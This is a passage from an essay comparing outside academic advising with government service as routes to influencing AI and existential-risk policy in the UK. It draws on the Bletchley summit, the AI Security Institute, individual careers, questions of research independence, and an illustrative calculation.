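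This advantage is unlikely to last. *How New Issues Become Polarized* notes that early American policymaking on AI appeared bipartisan, and uses a survey of 129 state legislators and debates over AI laws in three states to examine how partisanship develops. Once it does, the same research may no longer reach both parties. The Journalist's Resource describes an analysis of 25 years of US policy documents that found very little overlap between the studies cited by Democratic and Republican congressional committees, or by think tanks on the left and right. An adviser whom one party sees as an opponent may lose influence whenever that party is in power.

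Politicians may well listen more to scientists in an emergency. Nearly 60% of respondents to Nature's survey thought their governments had successfully taken science into account during the Covid-19 pandemic, even though most said governments don't routinely use scientific advice. This greater attention helps advisers who have a plan ready after a smaller disaster, but governments have to act on advice about human extinction before the event.

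Researchers could still settle some of these questions with trials, such as by briefing a random selection of legislators on existential risk and comparing how often they and other legislators ask questions or sponsor bills on it. There are too few countries for a similar trial of national policy. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in adoption from 30% to 40%, a trial would need about 350 governments in each group, and the UN has 193 members.

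Hjort and colleagues could treat adoption as a success because earlier experiments had shown that reminder letters work. A trial of influence could show whether advisers led a government to adopt a proposal on existential risk, but not whether the proposal was a good one, which could take decades to find out.

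## How advising compares with working in government

Researchers who want governments to act on existential risk can also become officials. *AI policy in the US government*, a guide from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, argues for this because chances to change policy come and go quickly, and people already in government can act on them. It adds that carrying out a good idea is often harder than having one, because it requires settling the details, winning over other agencies and drafting language that holds up.

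An adviser who stays at a university keeps the freedom to criticise a government in public and to spend years on a problem that no minister has asked about.

### Access to information

Officials can read documents that advisers never see. In 2021 the House of Lords committee on extreme risks found that the government prepared the National Security Risk Assessment, the classified basis for the public risk register, largely in secret. Nine expert groups checked some of the risks, but their membership was not readily available. Professor Tim Watson told the committee that departments tend to call in a specialist when a policy group needs one. He suggested lasting teams of officials, academics and business people who would get to know one another and work on many policies. An adviser who comes in for one meeting learns little about what the government already knows, and may tell officials things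 they have already heard.

Joining the government doesn't always give experts access to classified material. Ian Lisk, who chaired a partnership of public bodies that checked parts of the assessment, said that some of its agencies lacked the clearance to review the more classified material. According to GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, slow and restrictive vetting can also keep experts without a long history of UK residence out of classified discussions.

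Secrecy also gives officials a reason to want outside advisers. Roger Hargreaves, who ran the Cabinet Office's emergency planning secretariat, told a Lords committee that independent challenge was "probably our highest priority" for the next assessment. The committee read a restricted version and concluded that much of it could be public. If so, the government could reduce officials' advantage in access to information by publishing more.

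AI companies hold much of the information that matters, and AISI's staff test some models before release. But Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that AISI has no legal power to demand access to them. In September 2026 the White House asked AI companies to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews, and AISI waited 17 days to regain access. Its staff still see far more than most academics do, as long as the companies and the American government allow it.

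### Authority and timing

An adviser can recommend a rule, but officials have to write and enforce it. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, gave a historical example in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026). Parliament's laws to protect children in mills had achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 Parliament created a factory inspectorate, which started with only four inspectors.

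But most officials have little authority of their own. 80,000 Hours generally advises against a junior civil service job as a first step towards influence on AI, because promotion to a senior one usually takes a long time. Its older guide, *Working in US AI policy* (2019), used a very simple model to estimate that a federal employee in Washington would spend an average of 6% of a career, or about two and a half years out of 40, in the Senior Executive Service, the top grade of career officials. Political appointees have more influence over strategy, but they usually need ties to the president's party and lose their jobs when it loses the White House.

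Authority also makes mistakes more harmful. In its current guide, 80,000 Hours warns that a harmful policy is much harder to reverse than a misguided think-tank report, and that officials may give the public the false impression that somebody is managing a risk. It describes major opioid laws that Congress passed in 2016 and 2018, which mainly addressed prescriptions. Deaths kept rising through 2022, partly because illegal fentanyl had become the greater threat. 80,000 Hours uses this example to argue for more capable people in government, but the example also supports having researchers outside government who study how a threat is changing.

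Officials usually work on what ministers want now, which is a particular problem for rare disasters. A disaster with a 1% chance of happening each year has only about a 5% chance of happening during a five-year parliament. David Spiegelhalter and Alexandra Freeman, who studied risk communication at Cambridge, told the Lords that governments therefore have no incentive to prepare. An academic can work on such a risk before anyone in government is interested and have a proposal ready for when they are, but somebody in government must still remember it and use it.

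### The Bletchley summit and the founding of AISI

Officials and academics both contributed to the UK's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park and the founding of its AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023, so the two roles can be usefully compared there. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, decided that summer to hold the summit, which left a few months to negotiate with other governments and AI companies. His representative was Matt Clifford, a technology investor on a short-term appointment.

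A week after the summit, Clifford described the results to MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee (*Oral evidence*, 2023). All 28 countries that attended, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of the most advanced AI. Nine companies agreed to work with a group of governments on testing their next models for extreme risks before release. The countries also commissioned the scientific report that Bengio chairs, and two more summits were to follow. Clifford left the job two days after giving this evidence.

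Only people acting for the government could have made these agreements. The government decided which sessions China would attend, and AI companies agreed not to use the government's test questions in any future version of their models. Clifford also argued that companies could not properly test for some dangers alone, because they lacked the state's knowledge of the most serious cyber and biological threats.

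Academics supplied some of the ideas and much of the scientific credibility. Jess Whittlestone, who had worked at CSER, co-wrote two 2023 papers that GovAI's *Jess Whittlestone* lists among her main publications. One was about regulating "frontier AI" and the other was about testing models for extreme risks, both of which were central subjects at the summit. But Whittlestone had already left Cambridge for a think tank, and staff of AI companies also helped to write the papers, so any influence the papers had was only partly academic.

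According to a 2023 profile in TIME, Whittlestone spent much of her time before the summit advising officials. She encouraged them to involve specialists in AI ethics, and wanted commitments that went beyond the voluntary ones American companies had already made. The summit included sessions on bias and other harms to society, although many other people had also asked for this. The companies' agreement on testing was voluntary too, and three years later AISI still depended on their goodwill.

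Clifford expected governments to nominate mainly academics to the advisory panel for Bengio's report, but they mostly chose people from their own departments and agencies. They left much of the writing to university researchers.

In 2025, the UK joined the United States in refusing to sign a statement on AI at the Paris summit, and ministers changed the "Safety" in AISI's name to "Security". In *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, Rachovitsa, a law professor at Nottingham, calls this a sharp turn away from safety. Rachovitsa notes that AISI replaced "societal impacts" with "societal resilience" in its public material and dropped references to unequal outcomes. AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, said its focus had been on security from the start, according to UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*.

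Later events partly support Hogarth. In November 2026 AISI's two directors briefed the new prime minister in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), AISI said that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work on more powerful systems. These warnings go well beyond protecting AI from hackers, but they don't answer Rachovitsa's complaint about unequal outcomes and other social harms.

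Burnham then announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and said AI would top the agenda when the UK led the G20 in 2027. He credited his conversations with AISI and the heads of AI companies, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Few academics can brief a prime minister days before such an announcement. But a cyberattack on the welfare ministry had also just put AI in the news, and Narayan had already said in October that Burnham would make AI a focus of the G20 presidency. The letter may therefore have affected the urgency of the announcement more than its direction.

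### People who moved between the two

Jade Leung's career is probably the best example of what a move into government can achieve. She earned a doctorate in AI governance at Oxford and spent almost three years at the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of FHI. She joined OpenAI in 2021 and the UK government in October 2023. In August 2025 she became the prime minister's AI adviser while remaining AISI's chief technology officer, according to UKTN's *Former OpenAI lead named AI advisor to the prime minister*. She gave up both full-time posts in September 2026 for personal reasons. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) says she would keep two advisory roles in government and add a part-time fellowship at Stanford.

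Henry de Zoete, a former political adviser and technology entrepreneur, went from government to a university and back. He was Sunak's AI adviser until July 2024 and then became a visiting fellow at Oxford. According to his Oxford Martin School biography, *Henry de Zoete*, he led the UK's approach to AI, including the Bletchley summit and the creation of AISI. In March 2026 he took a part-time civil service job and kept the fellowship, as Trendall reported in *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role* (2026). That August he became AISI's director, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026).

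Nitarshan Rajkumar left the civil service after two years, which he said he had spent creating AISI, the summit and a national computing resource for AI research. Clifford and Hogarth praised him in UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service*. Whittlestone instead moved from Cambridge, where she had been deputy director of the programme that Ó hÉigeartaigh directs, to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, where she could advise officials without working in government.

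These accounts credit several people for the same institution. De Zoete is said to have led the work, Rajkumar to have co-created AISI, and Leung to have played a leading role in establishing it. These claims may all be true, but it is hard to say what would have happened without any one of them, so attribution is difficult inside government too.

Known careers are also a selected sample. Suppose 100 researchers join governments, five gain real influence, and journalists profile only those five. Someone who reads only the profiles will think the move nearly always works. Most of the praise also comes from colleagues and employers, often when somebody is leaving or starting a job. 80,000 Hours interviewed American officials for its 2019 guide. Most of those in middle and senior posts could describe having had a large positive effect, but 80,000 Hours could not check their stories. The officials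 said they more often stopped harmful policies than caused remarkably good ones, and journalists have little to write about when a policy never happens.

The selection leaves out useful officials as well as unsuccessful ones. Gabi Commatteo wrote key sections of the UK's white paper on AI regulation, ran a consultation with more than 400 participants and developed policy for Bletchley, according to Imperial College London's *2026 fellows*. She is much less well known than Clifford or Leung. Nate Burnikell, who signed the letter to Burnham with de Zoete, worked on Covid-19 and on housing Ukrainian refugees before AI, according to his government biography, *Nate Burnikell*. He reached AISI's leadership as a career official, without first becoming known for work on existential risk.

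People can also combine the two kinds of work. A 2024 job advert from the AI Safety Institute (AISI) offered loans, secondments and part-time work for 12 to 24 months. Officials can also take up university fellowships. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reports that Adam Beaumont, an official from GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency, started a policy fellowship at Cambridge shortly before he became AISI's interim director. A researcher on secondment gets some of an official's access and can return to a university afterwards, but may have to leave just after learning how the department works.

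People come and go quickly in these jobs, but AISI has survived two changes of prime minister, a change of governing party and the abolition of the department that housed it. By contrast, the Lords found that the government had suspended the ministerial committee on threats and hazards in July 2019, months before Covid-19.

### How independent academic advisers are

Officials can disagree with ministers in private but can't normally campaign against them. AISI publishes research, but its letter to Burnham became public because he asked for it. Rachovitsa, an academic, didn't need permission to criticise the government's change of direction. Part-time officials may also have other interests. De Zoete said in March 2026 that he had invested in more than 100 start-ups, which matters if any of them stand to gain from AI policy.

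Universities restrict their researchers in other ways. FHI said that Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy stopped it from hiring and raising funds from 2020, and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. The institute closed in April 2024. In his history of FHI, Sandberg recalls that an administrator counted the emails it took to get one small grant into the institute's account after the university had approved it, and there were 308. He also admits that FHI made serious mistakes in its dealings with the rest of the university. The faculty has said little publicly about its reasons, so most of the detail comes from FHI's side.

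Nothing in that account suggests that Oxford tried to control what FHI's researchers told governments. But an institute that can't hire will eventually have fewer people to give advice. The Centre for the Governance of AI had already left Oxford in 2021 to become an independent non-profit. Ord, FHI's best-known adviser, found another post at the university and could continue his work after the institute closed.

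Academics can also depend on their funders. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer of FHI and Luke Kemp of CSER argued that a narrow set of values dominated the study of existential risk, and that a field claiming to speak for humanity should include many more people's views. When they released the paper, Cremer wrote that some colleagues had urged them not to publish it, and that senior researchers feared criticising leading figures would mean losing grants. She called for the field to rely less on a few large donors with ties to effective altruism.

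One reasonable reply is that some early readers may simply have thought the paper was weak. A fear of losing funding also doesn't show that a donor would have withdrawn it, and Cremer and Kemp did publish while working at the two institutes most closely associated with the field. Donors paid for work on existential risk when few public funders were interested, and an adviser with private funding can risk annoying a minister more easily than an official, who depends on a single employer.

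These replies do more to answer the charge that donors punished critics than the worry about self-censorship, because nobody outside will know if a researcher drops a paper to protect a grant. Donors also choose which subjects to fund, so they can shape what governments hear without asking anyone to change a conclusion. Advisers could partly address this by telling officials who funds their work.

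### An illustrative sum

Suppose an official works on existential risk for 220 days a year, and an academic spends 20 days a year advising governments on it. If only the advice counts, the academic needs 11 times the official's effect per day to match the official's effect over the year.

That leaves out the academic's other 200 days. It also ignores replaceability, or how much of each person's effect would have happened without them. If the same share of the academic's advice and research would be lost without that person, the sum becomes:

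required multiple = 11 × (official's share lost ÷ academic's share lost) − 10 × value of a research day

Here the value of a research day is a fraction of the value of an official's day, before allowing for replaceability. The figures below are invented to show how much the answer can change.

| Official's effect lost without them | Academic's effect lost without them | Value of a research day | Required multiple |
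|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 11 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.5 | 6 |
| 20% | 50% | 0 | 4.4 |
| 20% | 50% | 0.25 | 1.9 |
| 50% | 10% | 0 | 55 |

An academic may do better by staying at the university if they have unusual knowledge and a well-qualified person is also applying for the government job, but they should probably take the job if many other witnesses are already making their point to a committee. The Chief Risk Officer proposal shows how advice can overlap, since several other witnesses also wanted an independent body.

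A day of advising could be worth 11 days of an official's work, because advisers can concentrate their 20 days on moments when a government is making a decision, while much of an official's year is routine. But the trials of briefings and research sessions found mostly modest effects, so an adviser shouldn't assume that a typical meeting is worth that much.

The sum also treats the two people's work as separate, though each often depends on the other. Twenty days of good advice may achieve nothing if nobody in a department has the time or authority to act on it, but could be far more useful to a department that has just hired its first official on the subject.
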